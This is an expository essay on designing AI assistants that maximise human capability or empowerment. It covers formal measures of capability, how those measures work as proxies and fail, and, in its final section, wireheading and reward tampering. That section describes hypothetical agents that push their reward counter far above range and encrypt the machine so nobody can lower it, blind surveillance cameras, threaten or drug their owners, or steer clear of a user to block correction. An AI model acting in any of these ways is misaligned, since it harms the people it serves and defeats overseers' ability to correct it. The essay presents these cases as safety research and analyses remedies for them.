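# Wireheading and proxy failure when an agent maximises capability

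## Capability, the goods behind it, and the claim to be tested

Some designs for artificial intelligence give a system the task of increasing what people are able to do, instead of the more familiar task of working out what people want and supplying it. Researchers have measured this capability as the options open to a person, the control a person's actions have over later events, or the range of goals a person could reach. The designers then don't have to define a good life. But people can become more capable without becoming better off, and a system that strongly optimises the measure may produce such cases, even if the measure of capability is accurate.

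The technical literature describes such systems in terms of agents, states, policies and objectives. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), built a small simulated world that illustrates all four. In a grid of squares, a simulated person tries to walk to a goal square but is obstructed by blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant, which can push the blocks, is the agent, the thing whose actions the designers shape. A state is a full description of the grid at one moment, giving the positions of the person and each block. A policy is the rule that determines which push the assistant makes in each state. An objective is the quantity the designers use to score outcomes, and training is a search for a policy that scores highly on it. An agent maximises an objective when no other policy available to it would score higher.

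The natural objective here would be a point each time the person reaches their destination. But the assistant cannot see which square the person is heading for, so Du and colleagues turned to capability.

### What people achieve and what they could achieve

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the term "capability" into philosophy in lectures in 1979. In Sen's terms, a person's functionings are what she actually is or does, such as being well nourished, travelling or holding a job, and her capability is the set of functionings she could achieve if she chose to. The standard example compares fasting with starving. As Ratti and Graves (2025) observe in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, both people lack food, so a record of functionings alone would not distinguish them. They differ in capability because only the person who is fasting could eat.

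To have a capability, a person must really be able to do or be the thing in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. Owning something doesn't guarantee a capability either, since a bicycle gives no mobility to someone who cannot ride it. Sen also does not measure capability just by counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. It also gives Sen's example that eradicating malaria from a district enlarges the capability of everyone there without adding to the number of their options.

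That last example already includes a judgement of worth in the notion of capability. Philosophers disagree about whether the notion should include one. One definition counts only doings and beings that people have reason to value, while a neutral definition also counts the ability to pollute or to kill. Both cause problems for a designer of AI systems. The value-laden definition requires the system to know which doings are worth having, which is the knowledge the designer hoped to do without. The neutral definition doesn't require this knowledge, but it admits capabilities that are at odds with human flourishing from the start, such as Ratti and Graves's example of becoming a hitman. The AI proposals mostly use the neutral definition, treating capability as whatever a person or agent is really able to do, be or bring about, whether or not they do it.

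### Why designers choose capability

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people's aims are hard to infer from their behaviour because people act against their own aims, change them, or do not know them. Du and colleagues measured how much a wrong inference can hinder the person being helped. One version of their assistant guessed the goal square from the person's movements and helped towards its best guess. Another, the capability assistant, had no list of goals and pushed blocks to enlarge the set of positions that the person and the blocks could end up in. In one set of trials, four blocks boxed the person in at the centre of the grid. When the guessing assistant had two candidate squares and one was the true goal, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when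 the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the goal square, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clue. With the capability assistant, the person always reached the goal but took longer, at 4.8 steps on average.

A simulated walker on a small grid is weak evidence about people. Still, it makes sense that acting on a good guess is faster than maximising capability, and that maximising capability works much better than acting on a bad guess.

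The experiment builds on "empowerment", a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* so that researchers would no longer need to design and adjust a separate objective for every case. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, later argued for using such a measure to help others. Agents with very different final goals tend to need the same intermediate things, such as staying alive and holding resources, and being able to reach many future states is perhaps the most general of these. An assistant that widens someone's choice therefore has a good chance of helping them, whatever their goal is, though Franzmeyer and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed in the worst case.

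The method has since been applied to ordinary software. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) goes further in theory. It proposes a system that holds no estimate of anyone's actual goals, only a wide set of possible ones, with the working hypothesis that this is enough to make the system both safe and useful. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest claim, that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

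Sen prefers capability to functionings for a different reason. A government that promotes capability lets people choose among ways of living, whereas one that promotes particular achievements has chosen for them. This is an argument from respect, so it would hold even if the government knew exactly what each citizen wanted. The argument from ignorance would fail once the goal was known, because an assistant that knew the goal square could clear the path to it and ignore the rest of the grid. So a designer who picks capability for lack of better information is using it as a proxy for something else, and has to ask how good a proxy it is.

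### From the measure to capability, and from capability to the goods

Suppose a household assistant has the job of increasing what Maria, a recent retiree, is able to do, and measures this partly by the places she could visit on a Sunday. Its timetable lists a bus to the coast that the company withdrew last year, so the score counts a trip she cannot make. The link between the measure and her true capability is faulty. Now suppose that the timetable and every other error of that sort have been corrected. The assistant finds Maria a flat beside the main railway station, and she takes it. She can now reach far more places, including her sister's house. But she used to live round the corner from her sister and dropped in most afternoons, and now they meet once a month and both are lonelier. The score correctly reflects that Maria can do more, but the link between her capability and the goods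 that made it worth having has failed.

"Underlying goods" is the general term for those things, whatever they are. They might be achieved goals, a life that goes well by some wider standard, or good experiences, and these can diverge from one another too. Sen distrusted feelings as a guide because people in severe deprivation often come to terms with it and report that they are content. He considered happiness one valuable functioning among many.

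Du and colleagues' experiment had a small measurement failure like the one with the bus. They also tried a faster, rougher estimate of the person's capability, based on how widely a sample of possible end positions was scattered. When the person was trapped in a corner of the grid, success fell from 100% to 99% with this estimate. They attributed the drop to the estimate's inaccuracy, which occasionally led the assistant to cover the goal.

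A capability measure is accurate when it equals true capability in every situation the agent could bring about. It must hold in every situation because a measure can be right in ordinary conditions and wrong in strange ones, and a maximising agent has reason to seek out any situation where the score is high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language models. Early in training, a high score correlates with real quality, but the correlation breaks down once the model's outputs become unlike those the score was built on. Accuracy in this sense also rules out wireheading, in which an agent raises a score by interfering with the process that produces it.

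No real measure comes close to perfect accuracy. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that whoever builds a measure has limited time and money, and that some of the relevant facts lie in the future. A journal, for example, cannot know whether a study will replicate before accepting it. Assuming perfect accuracy sets these problems aside, so any remaining failure must come from the relation between capability and the goods behind it. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives reason to expect such failure. It traces the failures of measurement systems in organisations to four causes: the difficulty of finding suitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations in ways that create perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. Perfect accuracy would solve the data problem, but it would not make capability correlate perfectly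 with a good life or settle what the capability was for.

A proxy is a quantity that someone optimises because it usually goes along with something else they want. Ellis and colleagues use the word this way when they write that the empowerment objective "acts as a proxy for the human's reward function", meaning the person's own scale of what is better and worse. So capability can be a proxy even when it is measured perfectly. In philosophy, capability theorists raise a similar objection to judging people's position by their resources. As the Stanford entry explains, resources are reliable proxies only if everyone is equally able to turn them into opportunities. People may differ just as much in how well they turn opportunities into goods.

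Gaming means reaching situations that score high on the objective but are poor in the underlying goods. It requires no intent to cheat, and Maria's assistant had none. This definition adapts a standard one from machine learning. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. Here capability replaces the proxy reward, and the goods replace the true reward.

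### The claim

The claim to be tested is that, even when a capability measure is accurate, an agent that maximises it can make people truly more capable and still leave them with less of the underlying goods than another available policy would have.

The word "can" allows two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that, for some pair of policies, the one with more capability yields less good. Machine-learning researchers call a reward and its proxy "hackable" when such a pair exists. A single sound example is enough to establish this claim. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes, however, that hackability leaves open whether the policy an agent ends up with does good or harm. The stronger claim is that maximising capability tends to lead to the bad cases, and that the loss in them is serious. Supporting it takes evidence about which routes to high capability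 are open to an agent, and how people live once the agent has taken them.

If capability is the whole good, both versions of the claim are false. More capability would then mean more good, so Maria would be better off in her new flat however lonely she felt there. Someone defending this view could add that the trains run every day and that how often she visits her sister is up to her. If capability is only one good among several, the claim can still be true, because the other goods may fall by more than capability rises. Sen at one point suggested a mixed view of this kind, with a "refined functioning" that counts the act of choosing as part of what a person achieves.

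The claim would also fail if capability tracked the goods closely enough wherever an agent could go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a proof along these lines. If the measure of capability looks far enough into the future, a high score guarantees a certain level of success at the person's goals, averaged over many possible goals spread evenly across all the states of the world. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable. Real people's goals are hardly spread so evenly. Maria's, for example, were concentrated on one house.

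### Whose capability

Maximising the same measure produces very different systems depending on whose capability is measured. Klyubin and colleagues meant an agent's own empowerment. An AI system that maximises its own capability accumulates knowledge, wealth and influence for itself, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* identifies such a system with the dangerous AI that is indifferent to people. Gaming the measure is then hardly the main concern, since the objective never referred to anyone else's good. The essay's hopeful claim is that a system maximising other people's capability instead would be friendly.

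Du, Franzmeyer, Ellis and their colleagues all studied an assistant that raises the capability of one person or one other agent. The contrast between capability and the goods is clearest in that setting, because both belong to the same individual. It becomes more complicated when a third party is involved. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports experiments in which an assistant that served one user took power away from a bystander. *Agentic AI* (2026) examines whether AI agents will empower their users and leaves aside whether that would be beneficial. It gives the legal example of the right to be forgotten, which empowers the person who wants information erased at the expense of those who would search for it or publish it.

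Heitzig and Potham therefore score a whole population, giving extra weight to the people with the least power. Such an objective can fail in a way that a single-person objective cannot, because total capability may rise while some people lose both capability and the goods that came with it. Those people lost the goods because they lost capability, so their loss is not evidence that capability and the goods diverge within a single life.

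## How capability is measured

Suppose four buses leave from outside Maria's flat, one each for the coast, the market, the hills and her sister's village. She boards one and spends the day wherever it takes her. Each of her four possible actions leads with certainty to a different outcome. Researchers have at least five ways of measuring her capability numerically in a situation like this, and small changes to the buses can make the results disagree.

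### Counting reachable options

The simplest method is to count the actions available to an agent. In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv recall that strategy in the board game Othello improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. They also explain that a count of actions is a poor measure of control, because two actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions.

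Counting outcomes instead of actions solves the problem of duplicates. Franzmeyer and colleagues define "discrete choice" as the number of states a person can reach, with any probability above zero, within a fixed number of steps. Du and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening the right two. If the market bus and the hills bus stopped in the same square, Maria's count would fall from four to three.

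Counting options works less well when chance is involved. If the coast bus breaks down nine Sundays in ten, the coast still counts as one full option. If the drivers draw their routes by lot after the passengers have boarded, Maria has no say in where she goes, but the count is still four because she could end up in any of the four places.

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their count discards probabilities, and they offer "entropic choice" as an alternative. This is the Shannon entropy of the state the person ends up in, which measures in bits how unpredictable that state is. Four equally likely destinations give 2 bits. A coast bus that rarely runs adds little under this measure. But entropy is the same whether Maria or the drivers cause the unpredictability, so she still scores 2 bits when the drivers draw lots.

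### Empowerment

Empowerment subtracts the part of the unpredictability that the person does not control. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel, with the person's action as the signal sent and a later state as the signal received. The mutual information between the action A and the later state S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left over afterwards. The result depends on how often the person takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value that any distribution p(a) over the actions can give:

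Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

For Maria's four reliable buses, the maximum comes from giving each bus a probability of one quarter. The uncertainty about where she will end up is then 2 bits before her choice is known and zero afterwards, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two buses go to the same square, the maximum comes from making the three destinations equally likely, and her empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the drivers draw lots, knowing her choice removes none of the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 0.

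In the general definition, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state n steps later. The maximising distribution is used only to compute the score. As Du and colleagues note, it never generates behaviour, so Maria doesn't have to board buses at random to have her 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

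The definition leaves the designer to decide what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which leaves the same page visible but feels different in the hands. They count only what the agent's own sensors register. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead uses a mathematical "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control.

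The choice of what the sensor registers can affect empowerment more than anything about the person's situation. If the sensor registers Maria's seat as well as her destination, and each bus has 40 free seats, her empowerment rises from 2 bits to log2 160, or about 7.3 bits. Neither figure contains measurement error. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that empowerment doesn't depend on whether an ability is useful, so a creature that can produce a flash it can see gains empowerment whether or not flashing in the dark benefits it.

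Empowerment also depends on the choice of horizon n. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a small environment where empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows. The paper also compares two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final stop independently, while in the other the first choice restricts the second. The standard definition does not capture this difference because it depends only on the state after the last step. One repair is to measure information about the whole path, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does, while also letting each action depend on what has happened so far.

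### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a measure called effective empowerment, which keeps the mutual information but drops the maximum. It is based on the actions people actually take in each state, with the assistant also behaving as it actually does. The immediate reason is that an assistant can observe how a person behaves but has no samples of how a more powerful person would behave.

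The measure has no fixed horizon. It compares the current action with a state drawn at random from the future, where each further step ahead is less likely by a factor γ, the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 the draw falls about ten steps ahead on average. Writing s+ for that future state, a for the person's action and s for the current state, the score is the expected sum

Effective empowerment = Σ γ^t × I(a; s+ | s), over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

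The sum covers future steps as well as the present one, so an assistant gains by steering the person towards states where their actions will matter later.

In Maria's case, we consider only her destination on a single Sunday. If she uses the four buses equally often, the information is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she visits her sister three Sundays in four and divides the rest evenly among the other three destinations, it is about 1.21 bits. If she visits her sister every Sunday, it is 0, although her empowerment is still 2 bits because all four buses still run.

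A score of zero seems wrong for someone who always gets where she wants to go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that the conflict arises because generating information requires variation in behaviour, whereas rational pursuit of a goal tends to remove it. The problem is smaller when goals change, because Maria's choice of bus then varies with what she wants that week. But effective empowerment depends partly on her habits, so even an accurate measurement of it does not show what she could do.

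### Attainable utility

Attainable utility, unlike these measures, refers to things a person might want. It does so through reward functions, which assign a number to each state or action according to how good it is. For a given reward function, the attainable utility of a state is the total discounted reward an agent would collect from that state onward by following the best possible policy.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the measure as a brake on an AI system, so the ability in question is the system's own. Their example is a factory robot whose designers may have given it the wrong reward function. The designers supply a set of additional reward functions, and the robot pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could do on them:

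Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the highest total reward the robot could get from reward function i after taking action a in state s. The penalty measures how much the action changes these values, up or down, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses because a robot that avoids being switched off has gained ability. The robot maximises its task reward minus λ times the rescaled penalty. In grid-world tests, as few as five randomly generated reward functions prevented side effects. The researchers take this as support for the idea that a robot better able to achieve one goal is usually better able to achieve others.

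According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a designer using the method must compute an optimal value function for every additional reward function, has no principled way to set λ, and gets no formal guarantee about how often the system will do something unwanted.

To turn attainable utility into a measure of capability, the paper on power-seeking averages it over a whole distribution of reward functions. With V_R(s) for the best total obtainable from state s under reward function R, the definition is

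POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the value of each of Maria's destinations is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and she stays where she gets off. She will choose the best destination, and the expected value of the best of N draws is N / (N + 1). Her expected value is therefore 0.8 with four destinations and 0.75 with three. When the drivers draw lots, it is 0.5, the average for a single destination. A fifth reliable bus would add only about 0.03, because one more draw usually doesn't beat the best of four.

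These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability falls on a reward function that gives reward only in a dead-end state, that state has the highest power. The even distribution in Maria's case is therefore a substantive assumption, because it makes her sister's village no more likely to matter to her than the market.

The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues formalise this with an example in which one state offers two outcomes that are easy to find. Another offers three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, among too many actions to search. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the state with three outcomes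 scores 0.75 and the other about 0.67. But if the agent cannot find the hidden actions, the state with three outcomes scores only 0.5. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the best policy with, informally, the best one the agent knows about. This variant is closer to capability in Sen's sense because it concerns what someone is really able to do.

### Goal-attainment power

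Heitzig and Potham build the person's limitations into the measure from the start. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which it counts as attained. For each goal g they compute C(g), the person's capability of attaining it. C(g) is 1 in a state where the goal already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. In every other state it is γ times its expected value one step later. So C(g) is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. The probability comes from a model of how this person would act if she had that goal, including her mistakes, and of how everyone else would act. Individual power adds up the results:

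Power = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g, with ζ > 1

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, six of which concern C(g). It may depend only on how probable the various courses of events are. It is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 exactly when the goal already holds. Before that, it depends only on the values it could take at the next step and their probabilities. It must rise smoothly as those values improve, and a possibility that two situations share must not affect which ranks higher. By a classic theorem about choice under risk, C(g) must then be an average of next-step values, up to some stretching of the scale. The axioms do not determine the stretching, so Heitzig and Potham take the simplest option, a plain discounted probability, and call this a pragmatic choice.

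Seven further axioms determine how to combine the goals, and these are strong enough to fix the formula:

- The names of the goals make no difference, and power rises smoothly with each C(g). A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their ranking, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. These four axioms together force a sum, in which each goal contributes some increasing function of C(g).
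- Shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Each goal's contribution must therefore rise faster the closer the goal is to certain.
- Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. The only functions that satisfy this are powers of C(g), and the previous axiom requires the exponent ζ to be above 1.
- Power adds up across unconnected parts of life. If Maria can also choose between two radio stations, her four destinations and two stations make eight combinations, and her power should be 2 bits plus 1 bit. This requires a logarithm.

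In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham already wanted power to add up in this way and used the same logarithm, but they called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". Their 2026 paper makes this requirement an axiom and derives the logarithm from it.

The preference for reliability is the most contestable axiom. A comparison from the 2025 paper, between a choice of two certain outcomes and a choice of two coin tosses, shows its effect. Suppose Maria has only two buses, and each driver tosses a coin, one to decide between the coast and the market, the other between the hills and her sister's village. She can reach each of the four places with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is 0 bits. If the two buses had certain destinations, the sum would be 2 and her power 1 bit. Empowerment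 is 1 bit in both cases, because her choice of bus settles one yes-or-no question either way. Average attainable utility is also higher with certain destinations, at 0.67 against 0.62.

The axioms allow any ζ above 1, and the authors' main argument for 2 is symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, her power is log2 k. If one outcome happens whatever she does, it is 0. If chance picks among the k outcomes and ζ = 2, her power is −log2 k, which is as far below 0 as full control is above it. So Maria scores −2 bits when the drivers draw lots and 0 if every bus goes to the coast, whereas her empowerment is 0 in both situations.

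An assistant could therefore raise her goal-attainment power by 2 bits by cancelling three routes and making the fourth certain. She would have no say in her destination before or after. Whether a fixed destination is better than a random one is a value judgement, and some people would prefer the random one. In the full proposal, scores cannot fall below zero, because every state must belong to at least one goal and the person always has that goal already. Simple one-choice examples like these omit this requirement.

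Modelling the person's mistakes makes a large difference to measured power. If Maria misreads the signs and boards the wrong bus one Sunday in five, each C(g) is 0.8 and her power falls from 2 bits to about 1.36. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits because it measures what she could do without error.

The list of goals has to be chosen, just as the sensor does for empowerment. Heitzig and Potham warn that the score is distorted when the list divides some goals into many more variations than others. If Maria can walk from the coast stop to any of twenty beaches, and the list has an entry for each, her score rises from 2 bits to about 4.5. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. The score then depends on how finely the system's model of the world distinguishes between states.

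### How far the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which maximising empowerment and maximising goal attainment require opposite policies. A person has three time steps and four possible goals, and an assistant chooses between two policies. The first policy blocks every route to the goals but lets the person use a board of seven unrelated switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes eight possibilities per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. The second policy freezes the switches and opens the routes. The person can then reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment picks the first policy, even though it makes every goal unattainable. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as the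 designer adds switches.

Relabelling the options also makes the two measures differ. Suppose someone swaps the signs on Maria's buses so that none goes where its sign says. Each bus still goes to one definite place, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. But if she trusts the signs, she can't attain any of her four goals.

Besides these designed cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had 50 states, and the person in it had eight actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be a goal. Within an environment, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal-attainment power averaged 0.58, which means the two measures ordered about 21% of pairs of states differently. They differed this often even though the test favoured agreement, since it had no useless switches or swapped labels and the simulated person always acted rationally. The test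 also used ζ = 1, which leaves out the preference for reliability.

An assistant can therefore measure capability without error and still have several different quantities to choose from. They require different information, and each leaves some decisions to the designer:

| Measure | Information about the person | Information about the world | Decisions left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable options | Which actions the person might take | Which states can follow, without their probabilities | What counts as a different state; number of steps |
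| Empowerment | Which actions are available; nothing about aims or habits | How likely each later state is after each sequence of actions | Sensor; horizon |
| Effective empowerment | How the person really acts in each state | Which states have followed which actions | Discount factor; whose behaviour to sample, and over what period |
| Attainable utility, averaged | Which actions are available, assuming the best use of them | How likely each state is after each action | Distribution of reward functions; discount factor |
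| Goal-attainment power | How the person would act under each possible goal, mistakes included | How likely each state is after each action, and how other people behave | List of possible goals; discount factor; ζ |

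## Wireheading and what accuracy rules out

The process that computes a capability score may involve stored numbers, sensors, a model of the world and people who supply information. A wireheading agent could interfere with any of these. The term comes from experiments on rats with wires in their brains.

### From rats to reward signals

According to a National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir, the psychologist James Olds came across the effect while using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat in an open test area. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Their rats would press a lever repeatedly for nothing but a brief pulse of current, from which Olds and Milner inferred that the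 current was rewarding in itself (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) shows how strong the effect is. When the pedal in a rat's box did nothing, the rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the most effective sites the rate reached 7,000 an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get more current, enduring more painful shocks to their feet than hungry rats would for food. In another test, Olds placed a rat that had gone 24 hours without food on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat received current halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

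Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the rats' behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but Olds's records are more mixed. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them pressed 1,000 times whether it had the pedal for an hour a day or for a full 24 hours.

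The rats also may not have enjoyed the current. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, its author and most other researchers in the 1980s thought wanting a reward was the same as liking it, until studies of food reward in rats led them to separate the two. Thousands of presses an hour show how much a rat wanted the current, but they are weaker evidence of how the current felt.

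In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, an agent receives a number called the reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. The designers intend the reward to be high when the agent does the task well. An agent that can produce the number directly can get a high reward without doing the task, like a rat that can press a pedal to stimulate the reward centres of its brain.

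Ring and Orseau (2011) represented this shortcut in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can give the box a small program, which the box applies to the input from the world before passing the result to the agent. Ring and Orseau worked out which of four idealised agents would use the box.

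A reinforcement learner would. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than P, because the box pays the full reward of 1 whenever it exists. Ignoring the box is worth less than P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

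An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that earns 0.9 may not switch until it is about 91% sure.

An agent that pursues a goal also uses the box if its designers defined the goal by what the agent observes, because it can make the box display success. An agent that tries to predict its own inputs uses the box too, since it can feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which has no reason to keep using the box because inputs it made up would teach it nothing about the rest of the world.

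An agent maximising its own empowerment would also use the box if empowerment is measured only by what the agent's sensors register. A sensor with eight possible readings can carry at most 3 bits, and a box that displays whichever reading the agent chooses provides all 3, however little the agent controls outside the box.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) considers the box a precise analogy to the rat experiment only for reinforcement learners, because other agents have no reward signal. A reinforcement learner may still be harmful once it has its reward. Ring and Orseau also studied a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, a reinforcement learner's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive, because the learner's reward is already at the maximum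 and only a change to its code could lower it.

### What an agent could tamper with

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) traces the path a reward takes to an agent and examines how the agent could interfere at each point.

The most direct way to wirehead is to change the reward signal. In one scenario, an automated system administrator notices that a number in the computer's memory matches its reward exactly. It raises the number far above the normal range, then encrypts the machine with a secret key so that nobody can lower the number. An agent could also alter the program that implements the reward function. If the manufacturer sends updates wirelessly, the agent could write an update that always gives the maximum reward. The new function would keep giving that reward, whereas changing the signal affects the reward at only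 one step.

An agent could also tamper with the inputs to its reward function. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime could short-circuit its cameras so that they show no crime. Where people supply the reward, an agent could influence them instead. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot that threatens to break one of its owner's vinyl records each time the owner gives it less than the maximum reward. It could also drug the owner or plant flattering stories in the owner's news feed.

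These cases differ from ordinary misspecification, in which the process works as designed but the designers chose the wrong thing to reward. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent learned to go round in a small circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly and crashing into other boats, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The points were genuine, but the rule for awarding them was wrong.

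An example from discussions among AI safety researchers shows that the boundary between wireheading and misspecification is blurred. Suppose a system that controls the weather earns reward for raising air pressure. If it rewrites its reward counter, or seizes the barometers and fixes their readings, it is clearly wireheading. The same seems true if it seals each barometer inside a small dome and pumps in air, although every barometer then correctly reports the pressure around it. But if it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise everywhere, which would be a disaster caused by misspecification. If the small domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, no particular size would mark the end of wireheading. One proposed test is whether the agent has taken over something much narrower than what the designers wanted to change, but narrowness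 is a matter of degree.

### Judging plans by the present objective

The standard remedy for tampering with the signal or the function changes how an agent compares its plans. At step k, an ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R_t(s_t), over future steps t

where s_t is the state of the world at step t and R_t is whatever reward function is in place by then. The agent can increase this sum by improving the states or by replacing the function. The remedy fixes the function at its present version:

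Σ R_k(s_t), over future steps t

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use this method, in 2007, for agents able to rewrite their own code. It works as follows:

1. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the states that each plan would lead to.
2. It scores those states with the reward function it has now.
3. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.
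4. At the next step it starts again, with whichever reward function it then has.

Suppose the agent's current reward function rewards diamonds in a goal area, and the agent considers replacing it with one that always returns the maximum reward. The agent can predict that this plan would produce an enormous reward signal. But the predicted states contain no extra diamonds, so the current function assigns the plan no added value. Everitt and Hutter describe this agent as evaluating simulations, whereas an ordinary learner simulates evaluations.

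A design of this kind can still behave in opposite ways when someone wants to correct its objective. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two floor tiles set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile reverses its setting. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent passes through the user's square, the user corrects both settings.

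| How the agent judges its plans | What its best policy does |
|---|---|
| By the future reward signal | Sets both payments to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present objective, allowing for the fact that a new objective would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By the present objective, as though its later actions would still follow that objective | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
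| By the user's intended objective, treating the user's corrections as evidence of it | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user never tampers with the tiles, but it stops the user from correcting its mistaken objective. A capability assistant built the same way would also prevent correction of any errors its designers left in the measure.

The remedy works only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for instance, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own settings.

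The remedy also doesn't protect the reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A function that counts diamonds in the image will reward the agent for the fakes, even if the agent uses the present version of the function. Hibbard proposed that the function should score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the image, since an agent that has added fakes can still keep track of where the real diamonds are. According to Everitt and colleagues, this works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going. They add that their methods prevent tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

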